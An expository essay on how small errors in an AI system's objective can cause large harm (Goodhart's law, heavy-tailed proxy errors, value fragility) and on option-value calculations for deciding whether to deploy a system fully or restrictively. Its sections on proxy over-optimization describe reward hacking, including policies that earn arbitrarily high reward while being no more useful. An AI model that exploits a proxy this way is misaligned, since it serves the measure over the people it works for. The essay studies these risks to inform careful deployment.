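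Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, explains geometrically how far a small value error can move the outcome. He considers the boundary formed by outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A small error moves the outcome a short way along this boundary if it is rounded, but can move it all the way to one end if it is flat. He gives the example of a robot that doesn't know which of two squares earns the reward. With constant returns it goes to the more likely square and stays there forever, but with even slightly diminishing returns it keeps visiting both. He thinks people fear over-optimization partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the objectives they write down often don't. A reader pointed out that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that using the wrong rate would bring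 back a milder version of the problem.

A complete list of attributes doesn't guarantee safety either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a case in which a slight reward error leads to the worst possible result, even though the reward omits no attributes (see "Choosing how much optimization to allow").

### Two remedies and what they assume

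Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first suggest making the robot hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. If the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain in its score is then an equal gain in utility. Suppose the recommender starts with diversity and well-being at 6 each and the other two attributes at 1. Holding diversity and well-being fixed leaves 28 units of attention for the other two, and utility can rise from 14 to about 19.5. But at the earlier starting point, diversity and well-being are at 7 each and take up 98 of the 100 units. The other two attributes have no room to improve, so the rule prevents all benefit as well as all harm. It also assumes that a robot can protect a large set of attributes that, by definition, nobody has listed for it.

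The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then changes the proxy, leaves it alone or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a small gain in revenue before the first check, so the best policy against the worst possible robot is to switch it off immediately.

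Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption of efficiency: the robot sacrifices no more than its proxy gains require. The person must also build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Then, within some distance of the current state, every gain in proxy score is also a gain in utility. This holds as long as the robot can't move further than that distance between checks, so halving its speed helps as much as checking twice as often. If the recommender took ten months to reach the peak of 20 from its starting point, a review after two years would come far too late.

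The two remedies work best together. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and we tell the robot to consider only revenue and diversity while holding the other two fixed, revenue and diversity both go to 5, and utility rises from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement quality and well-being raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least valuable attributes in this way leads to the best state, though the proof needs the difficult assumptions behind both remedies.

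The model also assumes that an attribute that has fallen to its floor can recover as soon as the proxy includes it. But a real community that has broken up may not come back when a developer adds "community" to the objective. If a deployment has a poor reversibility grade, the developer therefore has to correct the proxy before the damage happens, and the guarantee of improvement between checks matters much more than the ability to change course afterwards.

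### Does a near miss lose most of the future?

In the table, omitting one attribute reduced utility by only 13 per cent because utility was a sum. If the attributes are multiplied instead, the best state is still 5 of each, with a utility of 625. The slightly wrong weights give about 613, a loss of 2 per cent, but omitting any one attribute gives zero. Much of the argument about whether approximately right values would produce an approximately good future is about whether utility is closer to a sum or a product.

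In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind with every human value except boredom. It might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. Another mind might care about the feeling of discovery or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether that is possible. He concludes that "a single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some omissions would do this. The post contains little argument for this conclusion, which he says depends on about three-quarters of his earlier posts.

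In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge the results of evolution by the values it gave them, so their approval is no coincidence. Other readers questioned whether boredom would disappear, since any capable agent has to explore. Yudkowsky answered that most optimizers would explore only until further searching stopped helping, then repeat the best thing they had found.

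One reader compared human values to the 8,000-part scoring function of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who lost all the parts could rebuild an equally good function from the single aim of winning at chess. If values work like this, getting the aim right would be enough, because the details could be worked out from it. Another reader answered that the details can be aims in themselves. For example, people don't value friendship only because it helps them achieve something else.

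The most useful objection for a developer is about who holds power. A reader accepted that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise value function would probably make the universe dull, but argued that such optimization requires one agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage. With several competing agents, many values might survive without anyone making a special effort to preserve them. This would still be a bad outcome if an essential value were lost. But fragility depends partly on who has optimization power, and a company's choice about deployment can affect that.

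Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, states the idea more carefully. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. So a future is mostly great if having it for certain is better than a fifty-fifty gamble between that best future and extinction. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many futures would be mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if few would.

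One simple model treats the value of the future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The factors might include how people treat digital minds, what they take well-being to be, and how they divide up resources in space. A rich, free and happy society could get one of these badly wrong without anyone in it feeling that something was missing.

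Moorhouse and MacAskill find few moral views that could be easygoing. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a wonderful civilization that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Giving value an upper limit helps only in some cases. If good and bad things count separately, each with its own limit, a future can fall short because one part in $10^{22}$ of it is bad. If bad things are subtracted from good ones before the limit applies, the view becomes easygoing. But then a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one, which they find hard to believe.

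The product model is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it look. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series of essays, objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which seem easy to produce. The response also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. Nobody knows how many factors there are, so the model can give almost any answer. The model also draws each factor at random, whereas a developer with a nearly right specification presumably does better. If all five factors came out at 0.95, the product would be 0.77, which is a serious loss, but the future would still be mostly great. With a hundred factors at 0.95, the product would be 0.006.

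Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people may hit even a narrow target if they aim at it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against assuming that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best would be barren. Such a future might be the present world with all its harm and pain removed.

A developer deciding whether to deploy a system chooses among the available options, and a system that captures a minute fraction of some cosmic maximum could still be far better than no system. The fragility argument is strongest when a deployment would lock in the objective for a very long time. For a recommender that the developer can replace next year, the harm an omission from the objective would do in that year is a much better guide to whether to deploy it.

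### Why the tails of the error matter

Unlike the recommender's designers, who know exactly what their proxy omits, a developer usually knows only that the proxy is inaccurate, and more so in some cases than in others. Goodhart's law is the observation, first made about monetary policy, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Whether more optimization helps or harms depends largely on how often the measure is extremely wrong.

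El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. They treat optimization as selection: score many candidates on $M$ and keep the best fraction. Keeping a smaller fraction means optimizing harder. In most of their results, the size of the error has nothing to do with how good a candidate is.

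If goal and error both follow a normal distribution, candidates with higher scores still tend to be better, although the score becomes less informative among the top candidates. Extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare that, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains, a value known to be at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching five. A very high score is therefore more likely to combine a fairly large error with a fairly good candidate than to come from a huge error alone.

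Errors with a heavy tail behave differently. If the chance of an error exceeding a value were inversely proportional to the square of that value, an error known to exceed four would have a 64 per cent chance of exceeding five. An enormous score would then most likely come from an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal is limited to a fixed range and the error has a heavy tail, selecting harder at first improves the true result and then makes it worse, until the chosen candidates are no better on average than candidates picked at random. With an exponential tail, which lies between light and heavy, the result levels off. If the goal itself has a heavier tail than the error, the measure stays excellent, because the most extreme scores mostly come from extremely good candidates.

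A high correlation between measure and goal in testing is weak protection against harm from selecting on the measure. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that selection should be no narrower than the top fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is that correlation. The limit is roughly the top 48 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't predict where harm will begin, though. When they gave the goal a heavy tail too, harm appeared only around the top one in four million, although the rule would have put the limit near one in 256.

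El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose suggestions change what its user wants. The measure accounted for the user's underlying taste but underestimated how much past recommendations would shift it. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored about 56,500 on the true goal, while the setting the measure ranked first scored 986. They say that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate well with the goal across all settings and still give its top rank to a setting that does poorly on the goal, which is the setting a developer would choose.

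Errors that depend on the goal can be worse still. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance for every candidate, yet harder selection drives the true result down without limit, because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this kind of dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the dependence does no serious damage as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors are most likely where the goal is close to zero, its minimum, so strong selection pushes the goal towards that minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. A developer therefore needs to know which candidates have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

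Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores from real reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They also examined a common safeguard, which penalizes a model for behaving too differently from the model it started as. Loosening this penalty allows arbitrarily high utility if errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

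Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal in full, nobody can know the error's tail or find the point where optimization turns harmful before reaching it. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization. They are right that a sample can't reveal a tail it doesn't reach. But not knowing the tail's shape is no evidence that it is heavy, and the developer can learn something by having people carefully judge the highest-scoring outputs at each stage. If true quality stops rising while the proxy score keeps climbing, that is a warning, though a heavy tail could still lie just beyond the last test.

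A developer can sometimes bound the loss without knowing the tail. Choosing the state with the highest proxy score loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of the error $\xi$ across all the states the system can reach. When the recommender omits well-being and well-being can't fall below zero, the error ranges over 10 units and the actual loss is 2.7. If well-being can fall to −20, the error ranges over 30 units and the loss is 21. A developer who can't say what the proxy omits can therefore still reduce the worst possible loss by keeping the system away from states where whatever is missing could become very bad.

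## Calculating the value of waiting to learn

After grading how reversible a deployment is and estimating how much harm an error would do, a developer still has to decide whether to go ahead. Arrow and Fisher's method for decisions about wild land also applies here. The developer acts on a suspicion in the first period and may know by the second whether it was right.

### Four plans for one system

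Suppose a developer can choose between full deployment, which nobody can undo, and restricted deployment, in which a limited group uses the system and keeps its old way of doing the job. The figures below are net benefits to everyone affected, in millions of dollars, with later benefits discounted to today's value.

In the first period, full deployment yields 10 and restricted deployment yields 6. In the later period, full deployment yields 100 if the system's values are right and −200 if they are wrong. Restricted deployment yields 60 either way, because its users catch bad outputs before they do much harm. The developer estimates a 10 per cent chance that the values are wrong.

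| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment now | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | 80 |
| Restricted deployment for good | 6 + 60 | 66 |
| Restricted now, then choose again with no new information | 6 + 70 | 76 |
| Restricted now, then choose again knowing whether the values are right | 6 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 | 102 |

An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare only the first two plans, and full deployment would come out ahead by 14. Being able to postpone the choice doesn't help by itself. Without new information, the developer would face the same averages later, 70 for full deployment and 60 for restricted, and would expand anyway, having lost 4 by waiting. That same loss is why the third plan is worth 76 and not 80.

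A developer who first learns whether the AI's values are right will expand deployment nine times out of ten and keep it restricted the tenth time. That plan is worth 102, the most of the four, even though full deployment looked good on average.

To write this generally, let $f_1$ and $r_1$ be the first-period benefits of full and restricted deployment, and $f_2$ and $r_2$ the later benefits, which may depend on whether the values are right. With $E$ for a probability-weighted average, the four plans are worth

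$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{now}} &= f_1 + E[f_2] \\
V_{\text{never}} &= r_1 + E[r_2] \\
V_{\text{blind}} &= r_1 + \max(E[f_2],\, E[r_2]) \\
V_{\text{learn}} &= r_1 + E[\max(f_2,\, r_2)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the choice. Learning first can't be worse, because a developer who learns something can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made without it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

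Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use it to prove that when the choice is between developing everything and developing nothing, the prospect of learning never strengthens the case for developing now. Their proof assumes that the information arrives whatever the planner does in the first period. "Checking whether waiting closes other options" covers cases where the information depends on what the planner does.

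### Two quantities with similar names

The quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who is going to hold back in the first period anyway:

$$\text{quasi-option value} = V_{\text{learn}} - V_{\text{blind}} = 102 - 76 = 26.$$

A shorter calculation gives the same number. Learning changes the developer's later choice only if the values are wrong, which has a 10 per cent chance. In that case, the outcome is worth 60 instead of −200, a gain of 260. The expected gain from learning is therefore 10 per cent of 260, or 26.

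The real option value comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats an investment opportunity like a financial option, a right to buy something later without any duty to do so. It compares the best plan when waiting is possible with the best plan when the choice is now or never:

$$\text{real option value} = \max(V_{\text{learn}}, V_{\text{now}}) - \max(V_{\text{now}}, V_{\text{never}}) = 102 - 80 = 22.$$

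Writers have often confused these two quantities. The OECD manual defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments. That definition gives this developer a quasi-option value of 22, while the one used here gives 26. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two quantities are always equal, but his proof cancels the first-period benefits of the plans it compares as though they were the same. In the running example these benefits are 10 and 6, and that difference of 4 accounts for the gap between 26 and 22.

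*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Mensink and Requate pointed out the mistake in 2005 and that Fisher conceded it. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) then worked out exactly how quasi-option value and real option value are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one has postponed, and real option value is the net value of postponing given that one will learn.

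The working-paper version, Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), shows how to decide with either number. It needs two more quantities. One is the ordinary net present value, or the gain from acting now compared with never acting, which is 80 − 66 = 14. The other is what Traeger calls the simple option value, the worth of being able to act later even if nothing new comes to light. Here it is 76 − 66 = 10. Acting now is strictly better than postponing if and only if

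$$\text{net present value} > \text{quasi-option value} + \text{simple option value}.$$

In the example, 14 is less than 26 + 10, so the developer should wait. The shortfall of 22 is the real option value. Whenever this value is positive, the developer should wait. If it is zero, the developer should deploy now if the net present value is positive and drop the plan otherwise.

Leaving out the simple option value can reverse the decision. Suppose the chance of error is 3 per cent. Full deployment now has a net present value of 35. Waiting has a simple option value of 31, because most of the value of deploying would still be available later, and a quasi-option value of 7.8. These add up to 38.8, so waiting is better by 3.8. Comparing only the quasi-option value with 35 would wrongly favour deploying now.

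A positive quasi-option value doesn't show that waiting is better, either. With a 1 per cent chance of error, the quasi-option value is 2.6, but deploying now is worth 107 and waiting to learn only 105.6. *Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also notes that a report of positive "option value" is ambiguous until one knows which kind it means.

The 2015 finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use. Its example is a factory from Dixit and Pindyck's book, which costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now. From next year it will sell for either 300 or 100 forever, with equal chances. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth 600, committing today to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. The real option value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227. The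 paper criticises quasi-option value because it doesn't depend on what the factory would earn this year. Likewise, in the AI example, if full deployment yielded 20 in the first period instead of 10, the real option value would fall to 12 but the quasi-option value would stay at 26.

This is a good reason not to decide by quasi-option value alone. But because quasi-option value doesn't depend on the immediate benefits, it can serve as a limit on them.

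### The most a developer should give up

In the example, restriction reduces the developer's first-period benefit by 4. Suppose the reduction were $g$ instead, so that full deployment yielded $6 + g$. Deploying now would then be worth $76 + g$, and waiting to learn would still be worth 102. Waiting is better as long as $g$ is below 26, so the quasi-option value is also the largest first-period benefit worth giving up to learn.

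Fisher and Hanemann show that this holds whenever full deployment has the higher average in the later period, as it does here. If restricted deployment had the higher later average, the limit would be larger, because full deployment would also have to make up for the difference.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats the same number from a regulator's side as a "quasi-option tax", the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the choice if they could. If a developer ignored the possibility of learning, a regulator could charge 26 for full deployment in the first period. The developer would then go ahead only if the immediate advantage exceeded 26, which is the right test.

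The correct charge depends on what the developer already takes into account. Suppose a developer anticipates learning but bears none of the harm, so that a full deployment with the wrong values yields 0 for the company and −200 for society. The developer's quasi-option value is a tenth of 60, or 6, so it will wait if restriction costs it less than 6. Society would want it to wait at any cost below 26, and a charge of 20 would close that gap.

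Graham-Tomasi's tax equals the quasi-option value only because the example offers two choices. If the developer could choose any level of deployment, the tax would apply to the last small increase in deployment, while the quasi-option value would still apply to the whole plan. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise finds that some of the results for a yes-or-no choice need modifying when the amount of development can vary.

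The two option values also imply different prices for an audit. Suppose an auditor offers to find out, before the later period, whether the system's values are right. A developer who would otherwise deploy now should pay up to 22, because the audit raises the value of the best plan from 80 to 102. If a regulator had already ruled out full deployment in the first period, the best plan without the audit would be worth only 76, so the developer should pay up to 26.

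Neither number belongs in a list of benefits alongside revenue or time saved for users. The 102 already includes everything that learning contributes, so adding 26 to it would count the same gain twice. According to an environmental economics textbook quoted in the OECD manual, someone who has compared all the plans properly doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value, because they already know which plan is best. The number is still useful for explaining the decision to others and for judging how much the inputs would have to change to alter it.

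### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Full now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 102 | 26 | 22 |
| Chance of error is 1% | 107 | 105.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Chance of error is 3% | 101 | 104.8 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Chance of error is 50% | −40 | 86 | 20 | 20 |
| Full deployment yields −20 in the first period | 50 | 102 | 26 | 36 |
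| Restricted deployment later yields 30 if the values are wrong | 80 | 99 | 23 | 19 |
| Tests find half of all errors | 80 | 89 | 13 | 9 |
| Tests find 80% of errors but also flag 20% of sound systems | 80 | 89.6 | 13.6 | 9.6 |

The chance of error matters most to a developer who thinks they must choose now between full deployment and permanent restriction. For that developer, full deployment is better as long as the chance is below 14.7 per cent. If the developer can wait and learn, deploying now is best only if the chance is below 1.5 per cent. The option to wait therefore lowers the tolerable chance of error by a factor of almost ten, even for the same system.

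A developer can use this result without a precise estimate of the chance of error. Waiting is the best plan for any chance between 1.5 and 100 per cent, so a developer unsure whether it is 5 or 30 per cent doesn't need to decide. The developer must still judge whether the chance could plausibly be as low as 1 per cent, which may be hard for a new system.

Learning becomes more valuable as doubt grows, but only up to a point. The quasi-option value peaks at about 35, when the chance of error is 13.3 per cent. At that point, a developer with no new information would be indifferent between expanding later and staying restricted. If the chance of error is lower, the developer would expand by default, and learning might prevent a disaster. If it is higher, the developer would stay restricted by default, and learning might show that expansion is safe. Learning is worth little when the AI's values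 are almost certainly wrong, because there is little left to find out.

In the row where full deployment loses 20 at first, the system isn't ready, perhaps because nobody has trained the staff who will use it. The best now-or-never choice is permanent restriction, worth 66, and waiting improves on it by 36, which is the real option value. Of that, 26 comes from learning about the system's values and is the quasi-option value. The other 10 is the simple option value, which the developer would get just by launching later.

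The size of the error can matter more than its probability. In the recommender example from "Estimating what a small value error costs", leaving out one concern reduced the benefit by 13 per cent. If that were the only possible error here, full deployment with the wrong values would yield 87, which is more than the 60 from restricted deployment. The developer would expand even after discovering the error, so discovering it would have no value.

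Learning might also allow the developer to repair the system. If the developer could retrain it before expanding, without any loss, even the case with the wrong values would yield 100. The quasi-option value would rise to 30 for the original error of −200. For the 13 per cent error it would be 1.3, still less than the 4 lost by waiting.

Real tests miss some errors, so suppose the developer's tests find a fraction $d$ of all errors and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth $76 + 26d$, which beats deploying now if $d$ is above about 15 per cent. So a fairly poor test is enough to justify waiting in this example.

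False alarms are more damaging, because nine systems in ten are sound and each false alarm reduces benefits by 40. If a test finds 80 per cent of errors and flags 20 per cent of sound systems, waiting is still better than deploying now. If it flagged half of the sound systems, waiting would be worth 78.8, slightly less than deploying.

### When full deployment is partly reversible

The example has so far assumed that nobody can undo a full deployment. Now suppose that a developer who discovers an error can try to return to restricted deployment, and that the attempt fails with probability $k$. If the attempt succeeds, the return is free and immediate, and the later period yields 60 as before. With perfect tests, deploying now is worth $106 - 26k$, which exceeds the 102 from waiting when $k$ is below about 15 per cent. If withdrawal is reliable enough, it makes sense to take the extra benefit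 now and correct any mistake later.

Withdrawal is rarely free, though. If a successful reversal cost 20, the tolerable chance of failure would fall to about 8 per cent. At a cost of 40 or more, deploying now would never beat waiting, even if reversal were certain to work, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 cancels out the gain of 4 from deploying early.

Weak tests and imperfect reversal interact in a way that is easy to miss. Let $e$ be the chance of error, $d$ the fraction of errors the tests find, $k$ the chance that reversal fails, $S$ the loss that staying restricted would avoid and $g$ the first-period benefit that waiting gives up. If reversal costs nothing when it works, and a clean test result is enough to make the developer expand, waiting is better when

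$$e \times d \times k \times S > g.$$

With the original numbers, the left side is $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 260 = 26$ and the right side is 4. If tests find half of all errors and reversal fails 30 per cent of the time, the left side drops to 3.9 and deploying now is slightly better. Either change alone would still leave waiting better. Both changes reduce the left side because waiting helps only when the values are wrong, the tests reveal it, and the developer could not have corrected the problem after deployment.

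Bad tests lower the value of both plans, so this is not an argument for them, even though a developer who finds fewer errors has less reason to wait. With no working tests, waiting is worth 76 and deploying now is worth 80, compared with 102 and at least 80 when the tests are perfect. A developer without working tests should look for better ones before treating the formula as permission to deploy.

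The formula also assumes that the tests work equally well under either plan. Full deployment may reveal errors that would never appear in restricted use, which would favour deploying now. Full deployment may also make people less able or less willing to act on what they find, which would raise $k$. The same kind of calculation applies when the option being preserved is a person's power to overrule the system, which is covered in "Designing systems that preserve options and accept correction".

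### Estimates from forests, a lake and farms

Invented numbers can illustrate the method, but they aren't evidence of how large option values are in practice. The OECD manual finds few estimates in environmental economics, and those don't establish a typical size.

Fisher and Hanemann calculated the value of waiting to learn for the wild perennial relative of corn discovered in Mexico. They used a simplified version of estimated supply and demand curves for American corn and made up the other numbers. Preserving the land had a 25 per cent chance of producing any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. Developing it had a 90 per cent chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. The later benefits of development averaged $3.1 billion, and those of preservation averaged less than $0.8 billion.

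Even so, the option value was $328 million, so development was justified only if its immediate gain exceeded that figure. A planner who ignored learning would have developed for any immediate gain. The option could be worth this much even if preservation wasn't expected to be the better choice, because there was a small chance that preserving the land would turn out far more valuable than expected.

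*Forest Conservation in Costa Rica* (Bulte, van Soest and colleagues, 2002) calculates how much primary forest the humid part of Costa Rica should keep when the benefits of a standing forest are uncertain and rising. It uses stochastic dynamic programming, which extends the two-period calculation to many periods by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones and allowing for new information at each step.

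Uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation, but the upward trend in benefits strengthened it more. Even with the option value included, further deforestation could be justified from Costa Rica's point of view unless other countries paid for the benefits they received from the forests.

*The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan, 2001) describes a survey at Clear Lake, Iowa, that tested whether people consider the chance to learn when deciding what to pay. In the autumn of 2000, researchers sent questionnaires to 900 local households, and about 70 per cent of those that received one replied. The questionnaire asked whether they would vote for a programme to clean up the lake at a stated cost per household. Some versions described the vote as the last chance to act, while others promised a second vote one or five years later, after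 more research into the pollution.

Corrigan analysed 314 usable answers. Average willingness to pay was $1,152 when the vote was the last chance and $665 when people could wait. In the theory, this gap of $487, about 42 per cent of the higher figure, is a commitment cost, the discount people need before they will commit now and give up the chance to learn. The estimates are imprecise and the two groups' ranges of plausible values overlap, but the difference was statistically significant.

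A later analysis, *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment* (Corrigan, Kling and Zhao, 2008), again found that people who could wait for information were willing to pay significantly less. According to the OECD manual, the commitment cost in that study was more than 75 per cent of average willingness to pay, based on a sample of 158. The two analyses are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

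One of the survey's results didn't fit the theory, which predicts that greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Some people read that the clean-up would make the water clear to a depth of between 6 and 8 feet, and others read that the depth could be between 2 and 12 feet. The chance to wait reduced willingness to pay by $659 in the narrow-range group but by only $251 in the wide-range group, though the difference between the groups with a second vote wasn't statistically significant. Corrigan suggests that the uncertainty that matters may be about how much people would enjoy a cleaner lake, which the survey couldn't vary. If so, the relevant uncertainty was closer to uncertainty about values than about performance.

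The $487 may not all be the value of learning. The second group was offered both new research and another chance to vote, so someone who expected to learn nothing might still have voted no at a high price, knowing that this wouldn't end the programme. In Traeger's terms, the gap may include some simple option value. Restraint and environmental protection also don't always go together. The commitment at Clear Lake was to spend money on cleaning the water, so the value of waiting counted against the clean-up.

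Europe's decision about genetically modified crops is the closest parallel to the AI developer's problem, because the feared harm was irreversible and nobody could put a price on it. In 1998 the European Union (EU) stopped approving new varieties, partly out of concern that their genes would spread to wild plants. Economists responded by calculating how large the irreversible harm would have to be to justify waiting, instead of estimating the harm itself.

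Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002) made this calculation for weedkiller-tolerant sugar beet in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*. They estimated that banning it in Europe meant forgoing €169 million a year in benefits. They also found that the ban was right if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. Either figure could be used to make the ban look absurd or obviously sensible.

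Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, extended the method to maize. They studied insect-resistant maize in five countries and weedkiller-tolerant maize in nine, using French field trials, published estimates and European farm statistics. Releasing a crop also has some irreversible benefits, because lower use of pesticides and fuel prevents permanent damage. With $W$ for the reversible benefits and $R$ for the irreversible ones, the largest irreversible cost worth accepting is

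$$I^* = R + \frac{W}{h}.$$

The hurdle rate $h$ is greater than 1 because releasing the crop gives up the option to wait. If $h$ were 2, the release would have to bring in two euros of reversible benefit for each euro of irreversible cost that remained after subtracting irreversible benefits.

For insect-resistant maize in France, the reversible benefits were about €62 million a year and the tolerable cost was €54 million. These figures imply a hurdle rate of about 1.15, so accounting for the option to wait lowered the tolerable cost by only about 13 per cent. For weedkiller-tolerant maize in the Netherlands, each euro of irreversible cost needed about €5.50 of benefits to justify it. The same method can therefore make the value of waiting look minor in one case and decisive in another.

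Wesseler and colleagues thought the actual harm was unlikely to reach the tolerable level. For insect-resistant maize, that level was at least 72 times the irreversible benefit from using less pesticide and fuel, and they expected the new crops to affect the environment in similar ways to pesticides. They saw this as a good reason to release the maize immediately. Their argument is less convincing if the main concern is genes spreading in the wild, since pesticides, unlike genes, don't reproduce.

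They also found that the tolerable cost was less than €1 a year per person in every country, because a small group of farmers would receive all the benefits while the whole population would share the risk. Dividing by the population shows how little each citizen would have to care about the harm for waiting to be the right choice, but it doesn't change whether total benefits exceed total costs.

Waiting was expensive. Spain, which allowed insect-resistant maize early, gained about €135 million over roughly five years, while France gave up about €310 million. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) put the EU's annual loss from delaying three modified crops at about €309 million. A regulator who restricts a useful AI system should expect losses of this kind and compare them with the value of what they are likely to learn by waiting.

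For an AI developer, the weakest part of these studies is the hurdle rate. Wesseler and colleagues estimated it from past swings in farmers' profit margins, so it measures the value of waiting to find out how profitable maize will be and doesn't include uncertainty about the ecological harm. A developer who calculated a hurdle rate from revenue forecasts would likewise leave out uncertainty about the system's values.

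It is more useful to ask how bad an error would have to be to justify holding back from full deployment, because the developer can answer this without knowing how bad an error would actually be. In the running example, suppose the developer still sees a 10 per cent chance that the values are wrong but can't say what full deployment would yield if they are. If the choice is now or never, full deployment is better unless that figure is below −340. If the developer can wait and learn, full deployment now is better only if the figure is above 20. The developer therefore has a reason to wait whenever full deployment with the wrong values would be worth less than 20, compared with 60 for restricted deployment, even if the error would do no net harm.

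## Checking whether waiting closes other options

The case for waiting in the running example assumes that restricted deployment leaves every later choice open. That may be false, because a rival might act first, or patients might die before a treatment reaches them. Even when waiting closes no options, the prospect of learning can favour a bolder first step. A developer should check both points before relying on the figure of 102 for waiting.

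### When learning doesn't favour restraint

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a general condition for whether better information tomorrow should make people keep more options open today. Take a planner who can pave over some farmland now and more of it later. Let $x$ be the farmland kept today, and let $p$ be the probabilities the planner will give to each possible state of the world $z_i$ after some news arrives. The best result the planner can then expect is

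$$J(x,p) = \max_{y \in C(x)} \sum_i p_i\, U(x, y, z_i),$$

where $y$ is the later choice, $C(x)$ is the set of choices still open, and $U$ is the total value. Let $J_x$ be the gain in $J$ from keeping slightly more farmland today. If $x_B$ is the best choice when the planner expects better information and $x_W$ the best choice when they expect worse information, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J_x(x_B, p) \text{ convex in } p \;&\Rightarrow\; x_B \ge x_W \\
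J_x(x_B, p) \text{ concave in } p \;&\Rightarrow\; x_B \le x_W.
\end{aligned}
$$

If $J_x$ is neither convex (curving upwards) nor concave, the direction depends on what the planner will learn. Better information spreads the planner's later beliefs more widely around the same average. By Jensen's inequality, this raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one. The planner always gains from better information, but today's choice depends on whether that information makes an extra hectare of farmland more valuable.

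In this example, an extra hectare of farmland is useful later only if the news makes the planner want more farmland than is left. If the news makes the planner want more roads, they will pave the hectare anyway. Its later value is therefore zero or positive, which makes $J_x$ convex, so learning favours keeping more farmland. But the news affects today's choice only if it could reveal whether the planner will run short of farmland.

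In Epstein's savings example, the prospect of learning more can lead a person to save less. The person divides their wealth between three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. Money spent today is gone, so saving keeps options open. But better information will also help the person invest well, which makes them better off later and gives them less reason to save now. The prospect of learning increases saving if the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal, is below 1, and reduces it if it is above 1.

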